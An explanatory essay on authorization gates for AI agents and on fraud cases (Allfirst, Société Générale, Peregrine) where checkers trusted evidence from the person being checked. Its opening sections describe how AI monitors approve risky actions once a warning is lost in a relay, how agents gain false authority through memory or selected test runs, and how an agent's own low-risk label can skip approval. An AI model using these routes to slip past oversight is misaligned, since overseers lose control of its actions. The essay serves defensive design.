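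*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tests what can happen when the relay is another AI model. Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be acceptable only with verified authorization, such as a $480 refund, and asked AI monitors to approve or refuse them. One version of the note sent with each action said that a planning agent had asserted the action was authorized, and marked this as unverified. Another said only "this action is authorized". Without the warning, approval rose from 5% to 60% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% with Qwen2.5-14B. Those rates were about as high as when the note called the authorization verified.

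Ordinary processing can remove the warning even without an attacker. When Hu had one model summarize the note and another compress it for storage, three monitors approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions, compared with 5% or less when the warning was intact. A better summarizer kept the warning's wording in 98% of cases, yet the two monitors in that test still approved 43% to 48%. Typical summaries made the authorization the main statement and left the warning as a separate remark at the end. Most of the monitors were small models, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest current models. But a monitor of any size that receives only "this action is authorized" can't tell that there was once a warning.

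An agent can also authorize itself through a log, ticket or memory that it can write to, because its own statement can later be mistaken for an independent record. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, built a test in which one model keeps notes on who may do what, and a second model acts on those notes. A hidden ledger holds the true permissions. In one case, a buyer is allowed to order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, and an amendment later narrows this to lunches. A purchasing system then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments", a label that grants no permission. The note-keeping model copies the label into its notes on what the buyer may order, and a $6,000 order for refreshments goes through.

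Cerruti and colleagues say a memory contains false authority when it shows an action as allowed but the true permissions do not allow it. This happened for up to 45.4% of unauthorized requests when the model updated structured notes step by step. The second model acted on false authority in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers replaced the faulty notes with correct ones, the second model took the unauthorized action in 1 of 390 trials.

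They also fed a log of the acting model's decisions back to the note-keeper. The note-keeper created 171 permission records that cited only those log lines, against 4 in a control group that received neutral messages. The log therefore did become apparent authority, but in this test it mostly hindered permitted work. Unauthorized actions rose by less than three percentage points, while legitimate actions fell to 14.3 points below the control.

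Even entirely genuine evidence can mislead if the agent chooses which pieces the gate sees. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a faulty software change makes a test fail in 70% of runs. An agent that runs the test five times has an 83% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.7⁵), and it can attach only that run's log. A gate that ran the test five times itself and required five passes would approve the change only 0.24% of the time. Dykstra considers the risk greatest when the workflow that benefits from a conclusion also generates or selects the evidence for it. One example is a coding agent that writes a patch, writes the tests and certifies the results. Dykstra recommends checking such a patch against pre-existing tests that the agent neither wrote nor modified.

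The agent may still supply information the gate uses to find evidence, such as the order number in the refund gate, as long as nothing it could enter would get a forbidden action approved.

An agent can bypass an approval gate that relies on the agent's own risk label. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes how OpenHands, an open-source system for building coding agents, decides when to ask the user for approval. The system's built-in analyzer adds a risk field to each tool call for the agent to fill in. A policy uses that rating to decide which calls to hold for approval, with the threshold set to "high" by default. If the agent rates a destructive command as low risk, the command runs without the user being asked.

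A genuine approval can also end up covering a different action from the one that was approved. *Approval Laundering* (2026) tested this failure in a coding agent. The weak point in this case is how the approval is bound to the action, rather than the evidence.

### Biba's rule

Relays and logs cause trouble because a statement loses its origin on the way to the gate. Kenneth Biba developed a rule to prevent this in military computers in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Like Clark and Wilson a decade later, Biba was concerned with corrupted data rather than leaked secrets. One of his examples was a database of transport routes that many people may read but few should be able to change, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency.

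Biba gave every program and every piece of data an integrity level. Under his "low-water mark" policy, a program that reads something less trustworthy than itself drops to that level:

new level = min(old level, level of the data it read)

The program may then change only data at or below its new level. Biba proved that information passed through any number of programs can't end at a higher level than the one it started at, so data is no more trustworthy than its least trusted source.

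Suppose approval records have level 2 and the agent's statements have level 1. A summary that draws on both then has level 1, however confident it sounds. The level has to be a separate label that ordinary code maintains, because a model that rewrites the text could otherwise drop it. Hu similarly recommends attaching the verification status to each claim as structured data, but did not build such a system.

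Biba conceded that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior". A program's level can only fall, so it may lose the ability to change files it needs, and only restarting it restores that ability. An agent that reads emails and web pages all day would reach the lowest level almost immediately. Cerruti and colleagues had a similar problem when they kept a permission record only if all its cited sources had the authority to grant permissions. Unauthorized actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because the filter deleted valid permissions whose records also cited a colleague who lacked that authority.

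Labeling each value separately, as ToolFence does, is less drastic. An unreliable web page then lowers the level of an address copied from it, but not the level of the amount the user typed. This works best for values that a program can trace. When an agent writes a paragraph based on everything it has read, the only safe label is the lowest one.

A high level doesn't make a statement true, either. Even after the filtering, the memory showed false authority for 5.4% of unauthorized requests. Some records cited a person who really could grant permission but misstated what that person had allowed or whether the permission was still valid.

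### Self-reports as a reason to refuse

Gates should not ignore self-reports. In the invented example, a claim of authority raised the probability by only one point, but the absence of a claim lowered it from 90% to 47%. A missing claim was informative because the agent usually made one.

An explicit admission can be even stronger evidence. If an agent writes "I could not verify this customer's identity", it gives the gate a reason to refuse, and an agent trying to get the refund approved has no obvious motive to invent that. A contradiction is also useful, because it shows that the agent has either misunderstood its action or misrepresented it, as when it describes a command as read-only but the command deletes a folder. Either is a good reason to stop, so the gate doesn't need to determine which happened.

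This suggests a one-way rule: a self-report may count towards blocking an action, but it never suffices for allowing one. Let H(*a*, *e*) be a check that uses only the action and the independent evidence, and let B(*a*, *r*, *e*) be true when the self-report gives a reason to block. The gate is then

G(*a*, *r*, *e*) = allow only if H(*a*, *e*) = allow and B(*a*, *r*, *e*) is false.

The self-report appears only in B, and B can only turn an approval into a refusal. If a condition is false and H correctly refuses, no wording of the self-report can change the result, so the gate can't become self-authorization on any condition that H checks.

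OpenHands has since adopted a version of this. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, a newer component can combine the agent's risk rating with ratings from other analyzers, including fixed rules for commands such as catastrophic deletions. It uses the highest rating and counts a failed analyzer as "high", so the agent can raise the risk level but can't lower it. A dangerous command may still get through if none of the other analyzers recognizes it.

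Blocking actions based on self-reports can also stop legitimate ones. Suppose the gate in the invented example requires both the approval record and a claim from the agent, and that the two are independent once we know whether the action is authorized. The extra requirement stops about 88 more legitimate actions out of 10,000 and prevents, on average, 0.1 unauthorized actions. When the approval record is this reliable, a missing claim doesn't justify automatic refusal, though it might justify asking the user. In Hu's experiment, the "unverified" warning also reduced Llama's approval of harmless requests from 70% to 40%.

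A company might reasonably accept a reliable agent's claim of authority for inexpensive, reversible actions. If the agent claimed authority in only 0.1% of unauthorized cases, its claim would be about as informative as the approval record. But the company would need independent evidence to measure that rate, which could change with a new model, a new prompt or a malicious document in the agent's inbox. For a large payment or the deletion of live data, a past error rate is a poor substitute for checking the specific action.

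The one-way rule is most awkward when there is no independent evidence for a condition. H then has no basis for approval, and the agent's self-report can't provide one, even if it is true. The company has to connect the gate to a new data source, ask someone with first-hand knowledge, or leave the action blocked.

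## What happened when banks checked traders against the traders' own data?

At Barings, one man ran both the trading and the office that was supposed to check it. Two other banks gave those jobs to separate staff and still suffered huge frauds. Allfirst, a bank in Baltimore, lost $691 million through a currency trader, John Rusnak, whose scheme collapsed in February 2002. Société Générale, one of France's largest banks, lost €4.9 billion through Jérôme Kerviel, whose bets were discovered in January 2008. The checking staff at both banks did a good deal of checking, but much of their evidence came from the traders.

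### Front, middle and back office

A bank's trading operation usually has three parts. Traders buy and sell in the front office. The middle office estimates how much the bank could lose on their positions and compares the estimate with a limit. The back office completes each trade by confirming the terms with the counterparty (the bank or firm on the other side), sending or receiving the money, and entering the trade in the books.

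Allfirst had a different manager for each office, but all three reported to the same treasurer. The main account of what went wrong is Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002), which Allfirst's Irish parent company commissioned. It is usually called the Ludwig report, after Promontory's founder, Eugene Ludwig. The investigators had 30 days and Rusnak refused to speak to them, so they could say more about the bank's records than about his motives.

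### Assets out of nothing

Rusnak told his managers that he made money from small price differences between currency options and other currency contracts. Most of his real trades were simpler bets that the Japanese yen would rise. He made them using forwards, which are contracts to buy or sell a currency on a later date at a price fixed now. When the yen fell in about 1997, he lost heavily and hid the losses with options that didn't exist.

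An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to trade at a fixed price. A put option is a right to sell. The buyer pays for it up front with a fee called the premium. If the fixed price is far above the market price, the put is "deep in the money" and already valuable, so the premium is large.

Rusnak typically entered two fake options at once, supposedly with the Tokyo or Singapore branch of a large bank. In one, Allfirst sold a deep-in-the-money put on the yen. In the other, Allfirst bought a put at the same fixed price and for the same premium. Only the expiry dates differed: the option that Allfirst had sold expired the same day, and the one it had bought lasted about a month. With an invented premium of $10 million, the books would have changed like this:

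| | Cash | Option sold | Option bought | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rusnak enters the pair | +10 − 10 = 0 | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| The sold option expires that evening | 0 | 0 | +10 | +10 |

Allfirst now seemed to own an option worth $10 million, which hid $10 million of real losses. When the remaining option was about to expire, Rusnak replaced it with another fake one.

The trades made no sense on their face. An option that lasts a month should cost more than an otherwise identical one that lasts a day, and a bank that held a valuable option would use it rather than let it lapse. But Allfirst produced no report of options that expired on the day they were written, so nobody looked at them.

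The back office could have exposed the fakes by asking the supposed counterparties, and Allfirst's policy was to confirm every trade. At first Rusnak forged confirmations from brokers. He mostly stopped in September 1998, apparently because he had persuaded the employee who handled his trades that these pairs needed no confirmation. He argued that no net cash changed hands. Calling Asia would also have meant working in the middle of the night. The employee later said that skipping these confirmations had been approved at a meeting in early 2000, but the investigators could not confirm this, and the practice began well before then.

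Rusnak's argument relied on the data that the confirmation was meant to test. The premiums cancelled out because he had typed the same number twice. An agent that rates the risk of its own commands, as in OpenHands, has similar power over the information used to check it.

The back office sometimes asked about a missing confirmation, but it asked Rusnak himself. Once, in about June 2000, he produced a confirmation dated the day he was asked rather than the day he had booked the trade. Managers accepted it without exploring the obvious possibility that he had made the trade only after being asked.

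### The trader's spreadsheet

The middle office relied mainly on value at risk, an estimate of how much a set of positions could lose in unusually bad conditions. Allfirst's model simulated 1,000 possible sets of market conditions, calculated the profit or loss in each, and took the tenth-worst result. If *L*₁ is the largest simulated loss, *L*₂ the next largest and so on, then

VaR = *L*₁₀

and only about 1% of the simulated losses are larger. The model can be perfectly sound and still give a useless answer if the positions are false. Suppose a trader really holds *N* yen, and the yen's value changes by *d* in one simulation. The loss is −*Nd*. If he also enters a fake sale of *M* yen, with *M* smaller than *N*, the calculated loss becomes −(*N* − *M*)*d*. Every simulated loss shrinks by the same proportion, so

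reported VaR = (1 − *M*/*N*) × true VaR.

A fake sale that covers 95% of the position therefore hides 95% of the risk. More simulations or a better model of the currency market would not help.

Rusnak's value-at-risk limit was $1.55 million, and his reported figure rarely exceeded it. His fake options lowered the figure because they looked like protection against a fall in the yen. He also invented "holdovers", supposedly trades made too late in the day for the normal records, and never entered them in the trading system. The employee who was meant to independently check his value at risk took the holdovers from a spreadsheet fed by Rusnak's personal computer. Staff from the parent company later found holdovers on 52 of 58 days they sampled, and he sometimes left the same one in place for three days. Anyone who had looked for them among the next day's trades would have found them missing.

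The exchange rates took a similar route. A bank needs current rates to value its positions each day, and Allfirst's risk-control staff had once checked rates printed from Reuters, a financial data service. In 2000 an analyst proposed replacing this manual work with a spreadsheet that would take the rates directly from Reuters. Rusnak said he needed access to the rates to monitor his value at risk, and suggested supplying them from one of his files. The analyst agreed, and the rates then went from Rusnak's Reuters terminal to his computer, and from there to a database that all three offices used.

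Another analyst, who reviewed risk across the bank, spotted the problem in July 2000. She wrote in her notes that it was "a failed procedure" and that traders could technically manipulate the rates. When she asked why the back office didn't get its own rates, her colleague replied that Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for a Reuters feed.

She didn't alert senior management at that point. In early 2001 she and her successor asked Rusnak for the spreadsheet and found that the cells for the yen and the euro, his two main currencies, took their values from his computer, bypassing Reuters. The bank didn't fix this until October 2001, fourteen months after her first note. Even then, the download took place at Rusnak's terminal, though onto a disk only the back office could open.

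Nobody checked whether he had used the opportunity to manipulate the rates. Internal auditors were reassured because his rates matched an independent source at the time of the fix. Trading experts from the parent company later found that he had manipulated earlier rates and seemed to have stopped in April 2001, around the time the analysts obtained his spreadsheet. The auditors had compared only rates from after he had reason to be careful, so they missed the manipulation.

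The $10,000 feed alone would probably not have prevented the $691 million loss. False rates helped Rusnak stay within his limit on trading losses, but even with accurate rates, the fake options would still have been on the books. The investigators considered the missing confirmations the most critical lapse and wrote that no single deficiency caused the entire loss.

The auditors had nearly found the fake options in August 2000, when they tested whether the back office had properly confirmed a sample of 25 transactions. Only one was a currency option, and it was genuine. About half of the 63 currency options on the books at the time were fake, so a random sample of five would have included at least one fake about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵).

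### Twelve calls to Asia

In early December 2001, a back-office supervisor noticed two trade tickets without confirmations on the employee's desk. The employee explained that the trades offset each other and were with Asian counterparties. The supervisor answered that every trade needed a confirmation, and that these two did not offset each other anyway because they expired on different dates. He says he told the employee to confirm them and all similar trades, though the employee remembers a weaker instruction. The supervisor heard of no problem, so he assumed the confirmations had arrived.

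On 30 January 2002 he found two more unconfirmed tickets, and a search turned up twelve in all. That night the employee called the counterparties. They told him they either had no such options on their books or didn't trade them at all.

The next morning a senior manager told Rusnak about the problem, which gave him a chance to produce his own evidence. A day later, twelve written confirmations were on the employee's desk. The staff thought they looked fake. Rusnak had in fact made them on his computer with copied logos and kept them in a file called "fake docs".

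The back office insisted on confirming the trades by phone. Rusnak threatened to resign, and his supervisor warned that losing such a profitable trader would cost back-office jobs. Rusnak then promised to supply the phone number of the broker who had arranged the trades. He never did, and even if he had, a call to a number he had chosen would have been poor evidence. On Monday 4 February he didn't come to work.

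The fraud might soon have come out even without the calls. The treasurer had noticed that currency trading reached $25 billion in December and had decided to close Rusnak's positions, partly because he thought this would reveal any problems. But most of the damage had already happened by then. The hidden loss had grown from $90 million at the end of 1999 to $674 million two years later. According to The Treasurer (2004), a magazine for corporate finance staff, Rusnak pleaded guilty and was sentenced to seven and a half years.

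### Trades that disappeared before the check

Kerviel's job at Société Générale was to trade products that let clients bet on share prices and indexes, and to offset the risk this created for the bank. In 2007 he began making huge unauthorized bets with index futures, which are exchange-traded contracts whose value follows a share index such as Germany's DAX. By 18 January 2008 he held €49 billion of them, while his whole desk had a market-risk limit of €125 million.

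The limit applied to the net position, meaning purchases minus sales. If Kerviel bought €1 billion of futures, he could enter a fictitious sale of the same size, and the net position would read zero. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the final report by the bank's internal inspectors, counts 947 fictitious trades of this main type. The inspectors could not be sure they had found them all, and a few of the 947 may have been typing errors.

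Kerviel also had to hide profits, because by the end of 2007 he was €1.5 billion ahead but had declared earnings of only €43 million for the year. To do so, he recorded another 115 fictitious trades, mostly in pairs. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded buying 2,266,500 SolarWorld shares at €63 and selling the same number at €53, which created a false loss of €22.7 million.

A back office that contacted the counterparty would have exposed such a trade, so Kerviel gave his fakes features that delayed the contact, and cancelled them before it took place:

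| Feature of the fake trade | Effect on the checks |
|---|---|
| A start date far in the future | The back office would seek confirmation only a few days before that date. |
| A Société Générale subsidiary as counterparty | Nobody confirmed such trades, and the two sets of accounts were compared only monthly. |
| A placeholder such as "pending" as counterparty | The trade lowered the risk figures but did not pass into the back office's systems or the accounts. |

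He then entered new fakes to replace the cancelled ones. The bank had no control that looked at cancelled or modified trades.

Traders at National Australia Bank, which lost A$360 million in 2003, also exploited a predictable schedule. According to The Treasurer, they entered false trades or rates at about 8 a.m. to distort the previous day's results, then had an hour to correct them before the checks began at 9. An AI agent that can edit a record until a scheduled review has a similar opportunity, even if it can't influence the reviewer.

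### Seventy-four alerts

Kerviel's scheme did not go unnoticed. Société Générale's inspectors found 74 alerts about his trades, by which they meant e-mail exchanges that involved control staff and revealed an anomaly. They traced 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no established link for the other 10. (A press article on the interim findings, *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, gave an earlier count of 93.)

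Some of the anomalies were obvious. One fictitious trade was due to end on a Saturday. Another alert, in July 2007, concerned a €7 billion transaction with a placeholder as its counterparty. Kerviel caused one of the alerts himself by asking in December 2007 why the commissions on his trades were so high.

When staff found a discrepancy, they usually asked Kerviel about it. He would explain it, or correct or cancel the trade, and the discrepancy would disappear. The inspectors concluded that staff rarely broke the procedures but repeatedly took no initiative to verify what he told them. The procedures did not explicitly require them to. Staff also tended not to tell their superiors about an anomaly, even a very large one, unless a procedure required it.

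PwC (2008), an accounting firm that the board had asked to review the controls, found that staff contributed to this by treating a resolved discrepancy as confirmation of the explanation for it. If two systems disagree because one contains a fake trade, deleting the trade makes them agree again, but staff still don't know why the trade was there. A gate for an AI agent could fail in the same way if it rejects a request because two fields conflict, then accepts it as soon as the agent rewrites one of them.

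Seven times, Kerviel supported his answers to control staff by forwarding forged e-mails that appeared to come from other banks. Inspectors later searched the bank's e-mail archive, as the bank could have done at the time, and found none of the supposed originals.

An outside inquiry did little better. In November 2007 the futures exchange Eurex wrote to the bank twice about Kerviel's trading. In one question, Eurex mentioned the purchase of 6,000 DAX futures, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours. The compliance department asked Kerviel and passed on his explanations. Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) criticizes both that department and Kerviel's manager for accepting answers they had not verified. Eurex was also wrong about the direction of his positions, but his trading records with the exchange could have settled that.

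### Independent on the organization chart

Control staff often sent their questions to Kerviel's trading assistant, who recorded trades and ran basic checks on them. The assistant belonged to the operations division, which was separate from the front office. In July 2007 the middle office asked him about a mismatch between the front office's figures and the accounts. He asked Kerviel and forwarded his explanation unchanged. The middle office therefore received an answer from a formally independent unit, but its only source was Kerviel.

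The inspectors suspected that the assistant was an accomplice. He had entered more than a hundred of the fictitious trades, and on 31 December 2007 he sent Kerviel an e-mail whose subject line contained a figure very close to the hidden profit. The inspectors could not question him because of the criminal investigation, so they left the matter to the courts. Whether he was an accomplice made little difference to the person who received the answer in July, because an honest assistant who only relayed the explanation would have added no more evidence than a dishonest one.

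For a few months, the bank lacked even this nominal separation in approving traders' monthly earnings. Kerviel's direct manager left in January 2007, and the bank did not replace him until April. In the meantime, the desk's most senior trader formally approved most of the earnings without any effective check, and in March Kerviel himself approved those of his main trading unit. By the end of that month, his hidden futures position had reached about €5.5 billion.

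### The copy he could not cancel

At the end of 2007, Kerviel was hiding his profit behind eight fictitious forwards with a subsidiary. In early January he changed the counterparty on all eight to a small outside firm. On 7 January 2008 a daily risk report showed an enormous exposure to that firm. A support employee asked him about it and later admitted she hadn't understood his explanation. On 9 January he cancelled the trades. The alert disappeared the next day, and the risk department considered the matter closed.

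However, the finance department was already calculating how much capital the bank had to hold in case its counterparties failed to pay. It used its own copy of the trading data, received on 8 January, the day before Kerviel cancelled the trades. When the results came out on 15 January, the eight forwards produced a risk figure of about €3 billion. Colleagues pointed out that the trades no longer existed, but the finance staff were closing the 2007 accounts and needed to know how to treat the trades as of the end of December.

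Departments passed the question between them for three days. Kerviel claimed that one finance team had approved his way of recording the trades, but that team could find no record of this. The middle office reported that it had received matching confirmations, but Kerviel had forged them. At a meeting on 17 January he learned that the figure was so high because the bank had no agreement with the small firm to put up collateral against losses. He then said that his real counterparty was a different bank, which reduced the figure to about €390 million. The next day he sent a forged document to prove it.

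On Saturday 19 January, a manager proposed calling the other bank, and the call showed that the trade was fictitious. By Sunday the trader's bank had found the full position.

Société Générale's inspectors credit the capital calculation with exposing the fraud. Its data also came from Kerviel, since he had invented the forwards. But he could no longer change the copy used in the calculation, so he had to explain trades he would otherwise have removed. His explanation failed when someone checked it with a person other than him, twelve days after the first alert. He had been building up the €49 billion position throughout those twelve days.

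### What a question gives away

At both banks, the decisive evidence came from counterparties. Auditors call such evidence external confirmation, and the two banks' staff had failed to get it for different reasons. Allfirst's back office broke the bank's policy by not confirming every trade. Société Générale's staff mostly followed their procedures, which let them accept an explanation without testing it. Stricter obedience to the rules would therefore have helped much more at Allfirst than at Société Générale.

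Traders also learned from the banks' questions what they needed to fix. Rusnak forged twelve confirmations after a manager mentioned that they were missing. Kerviel changed his counterparty after learning in a meeting why the first one caused trouble. Many software gates similarly return the reason for a refusal so that the agent can try again. This is useful if the gate looks up the facts itself, as Sankar and colleagues' gate does, but if it relies on the agent's statements, the agent learns from each refusal what to write next time.

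### Supervision, staffing and other explanations

The official reports give several other explanations, some with strong support. Both sets of investigators blamed weak supervision. Rusnak's direct supervisor knew little about currency trading and defended him whenever the back office raised questions. The treasurer was responsible for both trading profits and the offices that checked them. At Société Générale, Kerviel's new manager had no experience of this kind of trading and did not look at Kerviel's trades in detail. The inspectors thought a better manager would probably have found the fraud sooner.

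The kind of supervision matters. Kerviel's manager told the inspectors that he trusted his traders to answer questions from him and from the control staff. A more energetic manager with the same attitude would have collected more explanations from Kerviel. In May 2001, the chief executive of Allfirst's parent company heard rumors of heavy trading and phoned the treasurer in Baltimore. The chief executive accepted the treasurer's reply that daily trading averaged $159 million. In the period after that reply, the true figure was at least three or four times that amount.

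Managers at Société Générale could have checked Kerviel's trading against data he did not control. His futures, like Leeson's, required deposits, and the clearing broker that collected them sent the bank a daily statement of the amount due for each account. From April 2007, Kerviel's trading accounted for about a quarter of the net deposits that his division paid to the broker's Frankfurt office, and in early November for as much as 60%. The middle office received these statements, but its job was only to cover the total, and it didn't know that one of the accounts was Kerviel's alone. The bank gave nobody the task of comparing this independent data with what Kerviel reported, which is the best evidence that the source of the data was not the only problem.

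That could equally count as a missing control, and the inspectors listed others. Nobody monitored cancelled trades, trades with distant start dates, or positions whose total value was large before offsetting purchases against sales. The bank began adding such checks within weeks. PwC also reviewed a plan to stop front-office staff from changing data in the middle office's software. These repairs were sensible, but a new check on cancelled trades would achieve little if the checker only asked the trader why he had cancelled. In one division, PwC found that a backlog of unreconciled trades was keeping staff from doing the new check on start dates.

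Understaffing made all of this worse. At Allfirst, one very inexperienced employee measured the risk of currency trading, and at most two auditors covered the whole treasury. At Société Générale, trading volumes in Kerviel's division doubled in a year while the middle office was chronically understaffed. Société Générale's *Report of the Board of Directors to the General Shareholders Meeting* (2008) adds that the control staff gave priority to the correct execution of trades and were not alert enough to fraud. Busy people are more likely to accept an explanation that lets them stop investigating. But understaffing can't fully explain the failure. Société Générale's control staff noticed dozens of anomalies and spent time writing to Kerviel about them, and at Allfirst, the first round of calls that exposed the fraud took one employee a single night.

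Collusion is the hardest explanation to assess. The investigators at Allfirst had no definitive basis for concluding that anyone else in the treasury knew of the fraud. At Société Générale, the suspicion about the assistant was serious, and an accomplice would have made it much easier to keep up hundreds of fake trades. But the phone call on 19 January would have worked whether or not the assistant was an accomplice. The inspectors also worked for the bank, which had some interest in emphasizing the trader's cunning, and PwC relied on their findings instead of investigating the fraud.

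The alerts were harder to interpret at the time than they look in hindsight. After the fraud, Société Générale's inspectors searched the bank's other trading desks for Kerviel's techniques and for similar warning signs. They examined 315 employees whose profiles called for a closer look and found no other fraud of this kind. A bank that treated every such sign as proof of wrongdoing would mostly accuse honest people. But a bank can call a counterparty without accusing anyone, and it can reserve these calls for amounts large enough to cause serious losses, such as a €7 billion trade with no named counterparty.

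## Which evidence do auditors trust, and why?

Phone calls to counterparties exposed the fake trades at Allfirst and Société Générale after colleagues had repeatedly accepted the traders' explanations. Auditors, the outside accountants who judge whether a company's financial statements are right, face a similar problem every year because many of the documents they see come from the managers who prepared those statements.

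In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow standards issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress established. These standards grade evidence mainly by its source and how it reached the auditor, rather than how convincing it looks.

### What makes evidence reliable

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, evidence must be relevant, meaning that it bears on the claim the auditor is testing, and it must be reliable. Suppose a company claims to have $10 million in a bank account. The main rules on reliability would rank the evidence roughly like this:

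| Rule | More reliable | Less reliable |
|---|---|---|
| A knowledgeable independent source is better than an internal one | A letter from the bank | The company's own ledger |
| Direct evidence is better than indirect evidence | The balance on the bank's website, which the auditor views herself | A screenshot of that page from the company |
| Originals are better than copies | The signed paper agreement that opened the account | A scan of the agreement |
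| Internal data is better when the company has effective controls over it | A ledger whose software logs every change | A spreadsheet that anyone in the finance department can edit |

All four rules limit the opportunities for anyone to change the information unnoticed before the auditor sees it. They hold only in general. The PCAOB's staff warn in *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* (2021) that information from an outside source may be less reliable if the company can influence that source, even indirectly.

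Auditors can't avoid using a company's internal data, because some records, such as a list of sales, may exist only in the company's own systems. They must therefore test whether the data is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over it. They need to test completeness separately because a list of debts can omit the largest one even if every entry is correct.

More evidence of the same type doesn't make up for poor quality. Ten printouts from one ledger add little to the first, just as ten reviewers who read the same claim add little to one reviewer. Auditors may question the company's staff, but they can't conclude from the answers alone that a control works. Société Générale's control staff mostly went no further than asking. When two sources disagree, the auditor has to do whatever further work is needed to resolve the disagreement.

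AS 1105 doesn't require auditors to be experts in detecting forgeries. They must do more work if something suggests that a document isn't authentic, but a good forgery may show no sign of it. How the document reached the auditor is therefore especially important, because an auditor who can't tell a forged bank letter from a real one may still be able to make sure that the letter came from the bank.

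### Outside documents that pass through the company

Much of an auditor's evidence comes from third parties but passes through the company, which could edit it before handing it over. Examples include a customer's purchase order and a bank's list of incoming payments. A new paragraph of AS 1105, .10A, covers such information when it is in electronic form. It applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For a company that uses the calendar year, the first audit under the paragraph covers 2026, so there is little experience with it yet.

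Under .10A, the auditor must understand where the company got the information and how it received, stored and processed it, including any changes it made. The auditor must also test either whether the company modified the information and what effect any changes had, or the company's controls over handling it.

During the rulemaking, commenters asked for guidance, particularly on the testing. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (September 2025) allows auditors to skip separate tests in some cases. The auditor considers the risk of a material misstatement, the importance of the information and the results of other audit work. If these leave no more than a remote possibility that someone has modified the information and made it unreliable, the board won't treat the missing test as a violation. The auditor still has to understand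 the source and the process.

The board's staff followed with three cases in the PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025):

- A company stores many small invoices from unrelated vendors as PDF files, exactly as they arrived. The risk is low, so the auditor needs no separate test.
- A company receives a daily feed of customer payments from its bank and converts it for its own accounting software. The auditor must test the converted data, for instance by comparing some payments with bank statements that she has already found reliable, or test the controls over the conversion.
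- A tax manager types official tax rates into the company's system. The auditor compares them with the rates on the tax authorities' websites, and needs no other test.

The comparison with official websites is the strongest of these checks because the company has no part in it. The weakness of the exemption for the invoices is that the auditor may learn how the company handles its files largely from the company itself, and a dishonest manager would say that nobody alters them. This hardly matters for a small invoice, because one forgery changes the total very little. But the company's own account would be a poor reason to trust a file that supports most of its cash.

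### Asking the bank directly

The PCAOB asks for stronger evidence for cash. Under its *AS 2310*, the auditor should confirm cash held at a bank with the bank, or look at the bank's own records directly. A confirmation is the bank's written reply to the auditor's request.

The auditor has to control the whole exchange with the bank. She chooses the accounts, finds someone at the bank who knows the balance, checks the address, and sends the request and receives the reply herself. If the bank sends its reply to the company, she asks the bank to resend it directly to her. Signs that someone may have intercepted the exchange include a reply from a different address, a missing signature, and no trace of the original request.

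The wording of the request also matters. An auditor can ask "Do you agree that the balance is $10 million?" or leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in. With a blank form, the bank clerk has to look up the figure, like the checker who re-enters an amount from a customer's letter. The PCAOB says a blank form may give more reliable evidence, though fewer people may reply because it takes more effort.

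Some confirmation requests ask for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. Silence may mean that the recipient agrees, ignored the letter or never received it. AS 2310 doesn't allow auditors to rely on such requests alone. A gate that runs an action unless somebody objects within ten minutes has the same problem.

If the auditor or the bank uses an outside service to carry the messages, the auditor must examine the service's protections against interception and must not use the service if the company could override them. Even a genuine reply may show that the money was there on 31 December without showing that the company had pledged it as security for a loan, so auditors should consider asking about loans and guarantees too.

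### What management's signature adds

Auditors also collect a signed letter in which managers state, among other things, that they have provided all financial records, disclosed any side agreements and reported any fraud they know of. AS 2805, reproduced in *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, treats these statements as evidence but "not a substitute" for the audit work needed to support an opinion. The standard requires the letter even when other evidence already supports its contents.

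The letter reduces misunderstandings and puts spoken assurances on record. If other evidence contradicts one of its statements, the auditor must investigate and consider whether management's other statements deserve trust. Auditors must not assume either that managers are honest or that they are dishonest.

Under AS 2805, management's own statement may be the best available evidence of what it intends to do. If a company plans to close a line of business, for example, there may be few records of the plan, so the auditor obtains a written statement of management's intent. A bank balance is different because the auditor can confirm it with the bank.

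### Peregrine's post office box

Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker, had to keep its customers' money in separate accounts. Its owner and chief executive, Russell Wasendorf, took that money and hid the shortfall with forged documents. The broker's audited statements for 2011 were overstated by more than $215 million, according to the CFTC (2013), the US futures regulator.

Wasendorf had the U.S. Bank statements delivered to him personally. According to farmdoc daily, an agricultural economics site at the University of Illinois, he began forging them systematically in 2006. He scanned them, changed the numbers in Photoshop, and replaced the bank's return address with a post office box he had rented in Cedar Falls.

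Wasendorf used the post office box to defeat the confirmations. Peregrine's outside auditor, Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, relied on the broker's accounting staff to prepare the request and identify the recipient. They gave her the form and the envelope, and she mailed them to the box. Wasendorf filled in the false balance, forged a bank employee's signature and sent the form back. Veraja-Snelling had sent the request and received the reply herself, as a confirmation requires, but she had let the company choose the recipient.

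Peregrine's other examiner, the National Futures Association (NFA), made a similar mistake. The NFA, the industry's self-regulatory body, mailed its own requests to the box. Its president said in the *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth* (2012) that the address came from a letter supposedly from the bank. Roth added that banks often use post office boxes for such requests, so the address itself was not suspicious. The forged replies showed about $207 million for February 2010 and $218 million for March 2011. The true balance was below $10 million both times, according to the NFA's emergency order, reproduced in Finance Magnates' *NFA publishes MRA action against PFG*.

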